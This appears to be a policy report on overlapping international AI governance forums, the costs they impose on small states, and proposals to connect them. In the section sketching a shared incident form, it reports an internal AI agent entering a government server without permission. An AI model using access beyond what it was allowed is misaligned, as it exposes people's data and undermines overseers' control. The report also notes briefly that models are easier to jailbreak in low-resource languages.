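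Pax Silica did not begin as a rival to any of these bodies, but the draft letter would turn it into one by making membership exclusive. WAICO's agreement, by contrast, does not stop members from joining other groups. Washington's security concern that a partner might pass technology or minerals to China is reasonable. Its complaint about "duplicative initiatives" is less convincing, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO mainly with training, joint projects and standards.

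The direct talks between the United States and China come closest to forum shopping because both governments had an alternative. The September leaders' call covered testing before release and sharing incidents. But the two governments took these subjects into talks where no other government can press them, and neither has accepted an obligation to third countries. China also calls the UN the main channel while discussing these subjects elsewhere.

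The timing counts against this reading. The first round of talks had taken place by the time Norway and Finland published their call, so neither Washington nor Beijing can have started the talks to escape it. Both also have good reasons to speak privately about the dangers each sees in the other's systems. The suspicion would grow if either government cited the dialogue as a reason to avoid commitments at the UN, but Guo's answer in September suggests that China, at least, was not doing so.

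## What do overlapping forums cost small and developing states?

Overlapping forums burden small states mainly by taking up officials' time, because a government with two or three people working on AI can't follow every body that deals with it. Travel costs are a smaller problem. Many of the bodies are also closed to small states, and missing the meetings where others write the rules may hurt them more than attending duplicate ones. However, more forums also give these governments more chances to take part.

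### Who takes part

The best-known figure on exclusion is that 118 countries belong to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. It comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also proposed an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The body examined seven initiatives: the OECD AI Principles, the G20's principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It counted a country as a participant only if the country took part in its own right, not just through the EU or the African Union.

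| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The advisory body left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so the figure covers only groups outside the UN. Including those texts would have reduced it to almost nothing. The figure also counts a government that attended the Bletchley summit for two days the same as one that helped draft the OECD Principles. The seven countries that belonged to all seven initiatives were necessarily the G7 members, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own.

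Of the 75 countries in at least one initiative in 2024, 54 were in two or more. Most of the duplicated effort therefore fell on governments that were already well represented, while most African and Asian governments were in none of the initiatives.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, repeated the figure of 118 excluded countries in 2025, according to AZERTAC's *118 countries remain excluded from AI governance*. Nobody seems to have updated the count since, although several initiatives have started, including a Chinese-led organisation with 38 founding members. UNCTAD (2025) also judged that most developing countries have "limited influence" over AI's direction despite having a lot at stake, though it did not measure influence directly.

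Attendance was much broader at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, where 163 countries sent delegations. Even if all 75 countries from the 2024 count came, more than 80 of the 118 must have come too. About 30 UN members sent nobody. However, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, about half as many people as the EU reported. The co-chairs and the EU may have counted different things, such as people in the room and people who registered. None of the figures shows how many delegates each country sent, which matters more to a small state than whether it was present.

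Kenya is the Network's only African member, and it has not yet run the models in a joint exercise. Tanner and colleagues report that France also involved Kenya in the G7's discussions in 2026, along with India, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. Kenya has no mandate to speak for the other 53 African countries in either forum.

African scientists can also contribute through the UN Panel. AI4D (2026), which connects AI laboratories across Africa, announced that three of its experts, from centres in Burkina Faso, Uganda and South Africa, had joined the Panel. None of these countries belongs to the Network. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so they can bring African evidence to the Panel but can't negotiate for their governments.

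### Why governments put capacity before safety

Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU gave rankings but no scores, so the gap between first and second could be small.

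One explanation is that poor countries outnumber rich ones, and every government counts equally in a UN consultation. Geography can't be the whole explanation, though, because more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so many of the researchers and campaigners who put safety first were probably from those regions too. Their governments, unlike them, have to find the electricity, computers and trained staff, and the UN is one of the few places where they can ask richer governments to help pay.

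Developing countries complain most often about money. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Two days after the Dialogue opened, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss what should follow it. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that they called financing the "largest and least-discussed dimension of the AI divide". Only 19 of the 180 represented governments, so this was mostly the opinion of civil society groups and academics.

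Governments may also rank capacity first because they can't make AI safe without it. At the same meeting, researchers preparing a report on AI safety in the Global South argued that weak institutions make failures harder to detect and that users can jailbreak models much more easily in languages with little digital text. A government without trained staff would not know that a chatbot's safeguards fail in its national language.

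Caribbean ministers already include some safety work when they describe capacity. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamas' innovation minister, warned that access to AI will mean little if a country can't use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, told the UN General Assembly in September that access means more than an internet connection. He listed computing power, data, research, skills, energy, investment and cybersecurity, according to SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026).

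The difference in priorities still affects how much overlap burdens small states. More bodies claim capacity-building than any other task, and each offers a different kind of help. A government that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is can read one or two reports, but one that wants help has to follow at least four bodies to find out which will provide it.

### What seven months of meetings would cost Saint Kitts and Nevis

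Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people, is a useful example because its UN ambassador, Mutryce Agatha Williams, will co-chair the next Dialogue. The table estimates what it would have cost the country to attend the main AI meetings open to it between June and December 2026, before adding the work of a co-chair. The estimate uses these assumptions, none of which comes from the government:

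- Two officials at home work on AI policy. Five diplomats work in New York, and nobody in Geneva follows AI.
- One person goes to each meeting, except in Geneva, where two go.
- Each day of a meeting needs one day of preparation and reporting. Travel takes a day each way.
- A return fare costs $800 within the Caribbean and $2,000 to Geneva. Hotels and meals cost $400 a day, including travel days.
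- The new co-chairs hold three one-day consultations in New York before the end of the year.
- The government may join the online meeting of leaders in October, and no donor pays for any travel.

| Meeting or task | When and where | People | Staff-days | Travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional ministerial summit on AI ethics | 25–26 June, Santo Domingo | 1 | 6 | $2,400 |
| The Dialogue | 6–7 July, Geneva | 2 | 12 | $7,200 |
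| AI for Good summit and WSIS Forum | Rest of the week to 11 July, Geneva | 2 | 16 | $3,200 |
| UN leaders' week | September, New York | 1 | 4 | – |
| Follow-up to the leaders' call | 28 October, online | 1 | 2 | – |
| Consultations on the second Dialogue | October to December, New York | 1 | 6 | – |
| Written comments, for example on the UN Panel's report | Any time | 1 | 5 | – |
| **Total** | | | **51** | **$12,800** |

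(The WSIS Forum is a yearly UN meeting on the information society.)

A state needed to send two people to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva because the sessions on AI's opportunities and on closing the gaps between countries ran at the same time on the first afternoon, according to the programme published by eTrade for all. Even two people could not have covered the whole week, which also included 24 side events, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

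The travel bill is modest even for a small government, but the staff time is more of a burden. An official has about 130 working days in seven months after holidays and leave, so the 41 days of work that fall to the capital would take up about 16% of its two AI officials' time. If each meeting day needed three days of preparation instead of one, which is plausible for non-specialists, the share would rise to about 27%. Both officials would also be away during the Geneva week, leaving nobody at home to work on AI.

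This is a low estimate because it counts only known meetings and leaves out most of the reading, such as the Safety Report. Even so, the six bodies themselves take up little of the calendar. The country could not attend the G7 summit in Évian, the Network's meeting in Seoul or the G20 summit in Miami. Almost everything in the table takes place under the UN or with one of its agencies, so merging the OECD's work with the G7's, for example, would hardly reduce the burden.

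Holding meetings together saves money. If the AI for Good summit had been in another month, the two officials would have needed a second pair of flights and four more days of travel. The UN plans to do the same in 2027, when the second Dialogue will take place immediately before or after a UN forum on science and technology in New York.

The government of Saint Kitts and Nevis probably does not attend every meeting. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026) lists delegations in Santo Domingo from Anguilla, Aruba, Barbados, Curaçao, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but not from Saint Kitts and Nevis. It may have had other reasons to stay away, but one would expect a government with so few people to skip a regional meeting.

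Co-chairing the Dialogue adds about 45 staff-days, nearly doubling the total, if it takes a third of the ambassador's time and half of an assistant's from her appointment on 16 October to the end of the year. A co-chair of the first Dialogue said they had worked for 248 days to make it happen. Williams and her South Korean colleague have 199 days, and their task of finding common understandings is harder. South Korea's larger diplomatic service and the UN secretariat can take on some of the work.

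### How small delegations cope in climate and trade talks

Small states have faced this problem for decades in climate talks, where dozens of meetings run in parallel. Since 1990 the Alliance of Small Island States has let small island states negotiate as a group. Members divide up the topics, and one country's negotiator can speak for all of them on a topic. The group was among the strongest supporters of the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which its members could hardly have won separately.

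Some World Trade Organization members have no office in Geneva, where the WTO meets, so it brings their officials to the city for regular briefings. Since 2001 a separate body, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, has also given developing countries low-cost legal help, which lets a government that can't afford its own trade lawyer use one for the few weeks it needs.

Both examples suggest that small states do better by sharing people than by trying to attend everything, but sharing would be harder on AI. The island alliance works within one main negotiation, and its members agree on the central issue because rising seas threaten all of them. On AI, small states would need people in several bodies, and the states' interests differ. Singapore has a government institute that tests models, while Saint Kitts and Nevis is still building digital public services. The Group of 77, which speaks for 134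 developing countries at the UN, is even more varied and includes governments on both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China.

A smaller regional group may work better. Saint Kitts and Nevis supports a Caribbean AI Task Force, and governments at the Santo Domingo summit endorsed a regional plan for 2026–2027. If neighbouring governments shared one AI specialist, each could attend only the meetings that mattered most to it and rely on the others' notes for the rest. They would have to trust one another to report accurately, which is easier among neighbours than among 134 countries.

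### Do more forums give small states more ways in?

Having several forums can help a small state because it may be influential in one of them even if it has little say in the others. Saint Kitts and Nevis could not have led a meeting at the G7 or in the Network. As co-chair of the Dialogue, it helps choose the topics, run the consultations and write the summary that every government will read. Williams can make sure small states' concerns are on the agenda, but because a co-chair has to be impartial, she can't argue for her government's position as an ordinary delegate would.

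Costa Rica got an idea into the wider debate with one speech in Geneva, without holding any special position. It called for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A month later the British think tank Chatham House recommended that groups of countries start with this. No government has yet adopted the idea.

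Singapore has had far more influence than its size would suggest. It led much of the Network's joint testing, gave its name to an international list of safety research priorities, and proposed the incident-reporting pilot that leaders discussed in October. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cites the research priorities as an example of countries that don't control frontier AI contributing to its safety. But Singapore is rich and already had an AI safety institute, and most small states couldn't match its influence without similar money and staff.

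More forums also mean more possible partners. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation, though American officials want members to choose between them. For Saint Kitts and Nevis, joining the Chinese-led organisation, which is based in Shanghai, would be politically difficult because the country has long had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing, even though the founding agreement is open to any state.

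The opposing argument is that more chances to speak do not give small states more influence. The people who met in Geneva after the Dialogue concluded that it had given them a platform but had not shown how their contributions affected the result. The Dialogue's summary repeats one of the small states' main points, that countries must build capacity and not just gain access (UN Innovation Network), but it includes no promise of money. A better test of their influence will be whether the common understandings in May 2027 include a specific commitment that small states asked for, such as funds for testing in their languages.

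Over the next year, governments will also be invited to the Dialogue in New York, an AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, and the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact in September. A government with two AI officials could reasonably concentrate on the UN meetings, where it has a vote, and follow the summit from home.

### Why India has the same problem with testing

India has enough diplomats and invitations to take part in these forums. It belongs to the G20, took part in the G7's discussions at Évian and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. But as of October 2026 it had no working AI safety institute. Its technology ministry announced one in January 2025, as a hub linked to companies and research centres across the country. The ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

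Rudra Chaudhuri, of an initiative linked to an Indian think tank, argued there in September that this leaves India unable to check the models its people use. No Indian body exists solely to test them. Researchers are developing benchmarks for Indian languages and conditions, but he said a benchmark is of little use without an institution to run it. The armed forces have the same problem, because officers want to know whether a model suits their needs and can't rely only on the company selling it.

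Chaudhuri also described the burden that many forums place on a large state. Pax Silica's working groups, the Dialogue, China's organisation and the leading AI companies may all produce standards that India will have to respond to. India has "a voice in most of these forums", he wrote, but little evidence of its own to support what it says. An Indian official could tell all four that a test doesn't work in Hindi or Tamil, but would have no results to show them.

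Kenya has far fewer seats than India, but the Network has already used its fraud tasks and its marking of Kiswahili answers. Chaudhuri claims that India could become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, but Kenya has already made a modest start. India would still have an advantage because of its size, since an institute with enough staff could test models in many more languages than Kenya's can.

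An institute would not by itself give India access to unreleased models, since even Britain's access depends on the goodwill of developers and, at times, of the US government. India might be able to bargain for access, because few companies would want to lose one of the world's largest markets for AI. Small states lack that bargaining power and would mostly have to test models that anyone can download.

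## How could the bodies be connected without merging them?

Governments could agree on common terms and forms, let work done for one body count at another, and ask the UN to keep track of who does what. Four proposals along these lines are under discussion and could all go ahead at once, but they differ widely in how many governments would have to agree.

| Proposal | Overlap it would reduce | Who would have to agree | Main cost |
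|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors and hooks | Companies describing the same practices in several formats | The OECD, the EU and the national bodies that write the forms | Analysts to compare texts and keep the comparisons current |
| The UN as coordinator | Scattered offers of capacity-building; competing sets of principles | UN member states, and the OECD and G7, which don't answer to the UN | A secretariat, with no new regular UN money |
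| Minimum viable interoperability | Rival definitions of incidents; repeated tests | Any group of willing governments | Little for shared terms, much more for tests in many languages |
| Linking the institutes to the UN Panel | Two scientific panels searching separately for the same test results | The Network's members and the Panel | Part of one or two jobs, if limited to published results |

### Anchors and hooks

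The "anchors and hooks" model links documents rather than institutions. It comes from *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit that the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft. The toolkit sorts governance texts by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, laws in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. It then plots them by subject, such as transparency or safety, to find links between them. An "anchor" is a text that others build on, and a "hook" is a text that extends an anchor to another subject or level.

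The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of discussions run by researchers at the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, took up the model in April 2026. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) gives the Hiroshima reporting framework as an example. The framework is an anchor for texts on identifying and managing risks, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

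Companies would benefit from a table, or "map", that matches the questions in one scheme to the requirements in another. Forum participants suggested mapping national frameworks to NIST's guide to managing AI risk, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Firms could then see that complying with one largely satisfies the others. CeSIA's comparison of the Hiroshima form with the EU rules is already such a map. Japan is making another with Southeast Asian countries, particularly Singapore. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the Geneva Dialogue that Japan had found far more in common than gaps, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

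Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the same session that his company had found mapping much harder, and had tried and failed to build an AI tool to match one set of rules to another. He said that "transparency" in one ISO standard means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU AI Act it means that a company can supply evidence such as system logs. Iida and Ahmed could both be right, because general principles are easier to match than detailed requirements. A map that covers only principles will therefore save a company little paperwork.

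Nobody has the authority to decide which texts are anchors, and every organisation has a reason to nominate its own. Forum participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts are called anchors that the label stops being useful. They thought the OECD's Principles and definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggested that the Hiroshima process could become the "backbone" of AI governance, but several leading developers have never filed a report under it. Microsoft has filed one, and would save work if regulators accepted it for other purposes.

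### The UN as coordinator

Camelli and de Mooij want the first two Dialogues to produce a roadmap with six annexes, which governments would negotiate. The annexes would cover testing of frontier models, information integrity, access to computing power and skills, the use of AI in public administration, compatible rules, and the institutions themselves. For the last, they suggest coordinating through a council, a mechanism among agencies, or an observatory. They argue that work on climate, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments brought scattered initiatives into a single agreement. Climate is a doubtful example, since the contradiction over hydrofluorocarbons lasted for more than two decades after governments had agreed on a climate treaty.

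Chatham House describes a lighter arrangement called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Small coalitions of countries would work on tasks such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing resources, and the UN's digital office would connect them through a partnerships hub. Tanner and colleagues report that a participant in the Forum's July discussion compared this kind of role to conducting an orchestra.

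The UN can't divide the work among these bodies, because the OECD and the G7 don't take instructions from it. The OECD supports the Dialogue's aim of making governance approaches compatible, but that doesn't mean it accepts the UN's direction. Governments have also been unwilling to pay for a stronger UN role. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the General Assembly did not support a fund for AI capacity-building under the UN Secretariat in 2024. The Assembly also sidestepped a proposal for a UN body to coordinate standards. Chatham House warns that the Dialogue could become a lower priority after a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027.

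An observatory is the most realistic of the three forms because it would need no power over anyone. If it listed who offers training, computing power or money for AI, and on what terms, a government with two AI officials would no longer have to follow four bodies to find out. It should not build another database of AI policies, since the OECD already has one. Participants in the Forum's April discussion suggested combining that database with the OECD's catalogue of tools and its company reports.

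### Minimum viable interoperability by 2027

Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safe AI in Geneva, said the world had enough AI principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She asked governments to make progress before the second Dialogue in May 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and methods for testing models in several languages. Each country would phase them in as its institutions allowed.

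Chatham House backed the idea because these measures are technical and "not overtly political", so governments could work on them despite tension between the great powers. That is true of some of the five measures, but risk classes are harder because a government that classifies a use of AI as high-risk has usually decided to regulate it. An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates told the session that "high-risk AI" means something different to every regulator. The EU bases most of its classes on how people use a system, while the United States relies largely on voluntary rules for particular sectors.

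One participant in the Forum's April discussion argued that technical formats and the meaning of terms should be interoperable, while laws should be compatible, so that different rules can coexist. Confusing the two goals can make a disputed political choice look like a technical necessity. On this view, governments could agree by 2027 on how to describe a risk and leave each country to decide how serious it is.

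Costa Rica did not say in its speech which body should do this work, and by early December only five months remained. A group of officials could draft a glossary in a few months, but multilingual testing takes more resources because, as the Network's members found, it needs native speakers.

Latvia asked the Dialogue to add the origin of training data to the list. Latvian researchers gathering text for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network, and they had no channel for warning other developers. None of the incident schemes described earlier is designed for this problem.

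### Linking the institutes to the UN Panel

Finlay proposed connecting the institutes with the Panel. The arguments about security and independence apply mainly to confidential results, so the simplest version would share only the members' published results. Once a year, the Network's coordinator, currently the UK, could send the Panel a list of these results, with the model, the method and the main figures in a common format. Developers would have nothing new to approve. The United States would have to accept the list as a member of the Network, which is uncertain because it opposes the Panel, but the other members could send their results without the United States.

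After the Geneva meeting, an Atlantic Council commentary went further, proposing that institutes in different countries form a federated network without central control and exchange benchmarks and methods. Regional groups, such as a council on AI set up by the Smart Africa alliance, would contribute local expertise. The institutes would also take on data governance, privacy and incident reporting. These added tasks would be a lot of work for bodies as small as CAISI and could overlap with the work of data protection authorities.

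### One incident form for several bodies

There is not yet a form that the OECD, the EU, California and the US federal government would all accept. The table sketches one based on the OECD's template and shows how OpenAI could have filled it in for the Medicare breach.

| Field | How current schemes differ | What a shared form would need | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | The EU and California require reports from developers; Singapore also wants them from users of AI | The reporter's role: developer, operator, user or victim | OpenAI, as developer and operator |
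| The AI system | Legal duties depend on the type of model | Model name and version, and whether it was public | An internal agent |
| Dates | Legal deadlines start when the company learns of the incident | Separate dates for the event, its discovery and the report | 19 June; by 12 August; 10 September |
| What the system did | The OECD form focuses on harm, the US agencies' definition on actions that nobody instructed | A plain account, and whether anyone instructed or tricked the system | Entered a government server without permission; no sign of an attacker |
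| Harm | Each scheme sets its own threshold | Numbers of deaths and injuries, cost of damage, services disrupted | No evidence of access to patient records |
| Near miss | The EU requires actual harm; Singapore wants near misses included | What could have happened, and what prevented it | Possible exposure of health data |
| Who was affected | Most schemes don't require a warning to other countries | The organisation, its country and an emergency contact | Services Australia |
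| Who may read it | The OECD monitor is public; California's reports are confidential | Separate permissions for each field | Technical details for Australian authorities, a summary for everyone |

Agreeing on dates or model names is mostly a matter of format, but the fields on harm need more care. The EU and California have each written their own definition of a "serious" incident into law, so they would have to agree on one before a shared form could use the term. If the form instead recorded the number of people hurt and the services disrupted, each authority could apply its own threshold to the same facts. California might then set the Medicare report aside while US agencies counted the event as a control incident.

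The last field is the hardest. Companies already have legal reasons to report vaguely, and sending one report to several governments would give them more. The form would therefore have to let a company send technical details immediately to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity authority, and a summary without names to the OECD later. It would also have to accept incomplete reports, because the shortest deadlines are a day or two and a company may not know the cause by then.

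The EU's AI Office and California's emergency office could probably accept such a form without changing their laws if it contained every fact their rules require. New York and California have already coordinated on how to define AI incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues, so separate governments can coordinate when they want to. The OECD is the natural body to maintain the form because it wrote the template. The main cost would be staffing, since national authorities need people on duty to read the reports.

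### The case for leaving the bodies alone

Kerry and colleagues argue that governments should expand the scattered network instead of consolidating it. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but see these as "natural experiments", some of which will succeed and others fail. Partnership on AI's planned hub could be one such experiment, because its independent assessments will let companies and readers find out whether outside checking is worthwhile. The argument is weaker if nobody compares the results, and international bodies that fail often survive anyway.

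Separate bodies also cope better when a major power withdraws its support. The United States declined to sign the 2026 Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel's members, but the Safety Report and the Panel's own report still came out. A single organisation that depended on American money or approval might have produced neither. Connecting the bodies too closely could weaken this protection. Even now, the Panel would suffer if Britain stopped paying for the Safety Report. Any link should leave each body able to work without the other.

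Kerry and colleagues also credit small groups with speed, and their history of the G7 shows that ideas can spread without a coordinator. A study of AI that Japan proposed to the G7's digital ministers in 2016 grew into the OECD Principles, and Japan later used the G7 again to start the Hiroshima process. This route works well for ideas from rich countries. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the G7's results need to reach more governments, but the scattered system has no comparable route for ideas from Costa Rica or Kenya.

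### The case for more centralisation

Giving one body the job of making trust in AI work in practice would make someone responsible for it. The Atlantic Council commentary finds it still unclear who has that job, and the Medicare case suggests that nobody does for cross-border incidents. Finlay's example of a single body comes from aviation. Governments founded a UN agency, ICAO, in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with one framework, and accident rates later fell dramatically. An EU data protection official made the same comparison in Geneva, noting that the same safety rules apply to planes in Kabul and New York.

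The other argument is cost. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the session that fragmented rules burden small companies and developers from low-income countries most, because they can't afford to deal with several regimes. Fragmentation may also leave weaker states to adopt frameworks that don't fit their circumstances. Gill's office would gain from a larger UN role, but Infosys would not, and it also complained about having to comply with many rules.

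Centralising takes effort even within one government. In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates combined three mandates, for AI, digital government and data, that separate federal entities had held. The foreign ministry adviser said that aligning research rules among government, industry and universities had been hard even though they shared a national interest, and that it would be far harder among more than 190 countries.

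The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI partially merged in 2024, pooling their members and expert networks. This was easier because many governments already belonged to both. A merger between the OECD and the UN bodies would not have that advantage. Governments could still centralise single tasks. If they made the OECD responsible for incident categories and the Network for test methods, outsiders would know whom to ask, and both bodies could keep their other work.

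### What internet governance suggests

No central body governs the internet. A loose group of organisations, with limited government involvement, sets the protocols that let networks exchange traffic. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names. It began as a non-profit corporation with a board appointed by a US agency. When the United States gave up its role, the board became accountable to the internet's users and operators instead. Kerry and colleagues, one of whom worked on that change, conclude that independent organisations can cooperate internationally for decades without a government in charge.

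The bodies could follow the internet's example by standardising the connections between them while remaining separate. A shared incident form would do for regulators roughly what a protocol does for networks. But network owners adopt internet protocols out of self-interest, because a network that ignores them can't reach the others, whereas a developer loses nothing by ignoring a voluntary incident form. AI governance also involves many more political choices than routing traffic does. Kerry and colleagues also warn that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards.

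Governments would therefore have to create the pressure that technical necessity creates on the internet. Australia has an early opportunity to do this because its promised national standards are supposed to set out how companies notify the government of incidents. If Australia based its form on the OECD's template, and the reporting law planned for 2027 made that form compulsory, the largest developers would have to learn to fill it in. Other governments could then accept the same form with little extra work for the companies or themselves.
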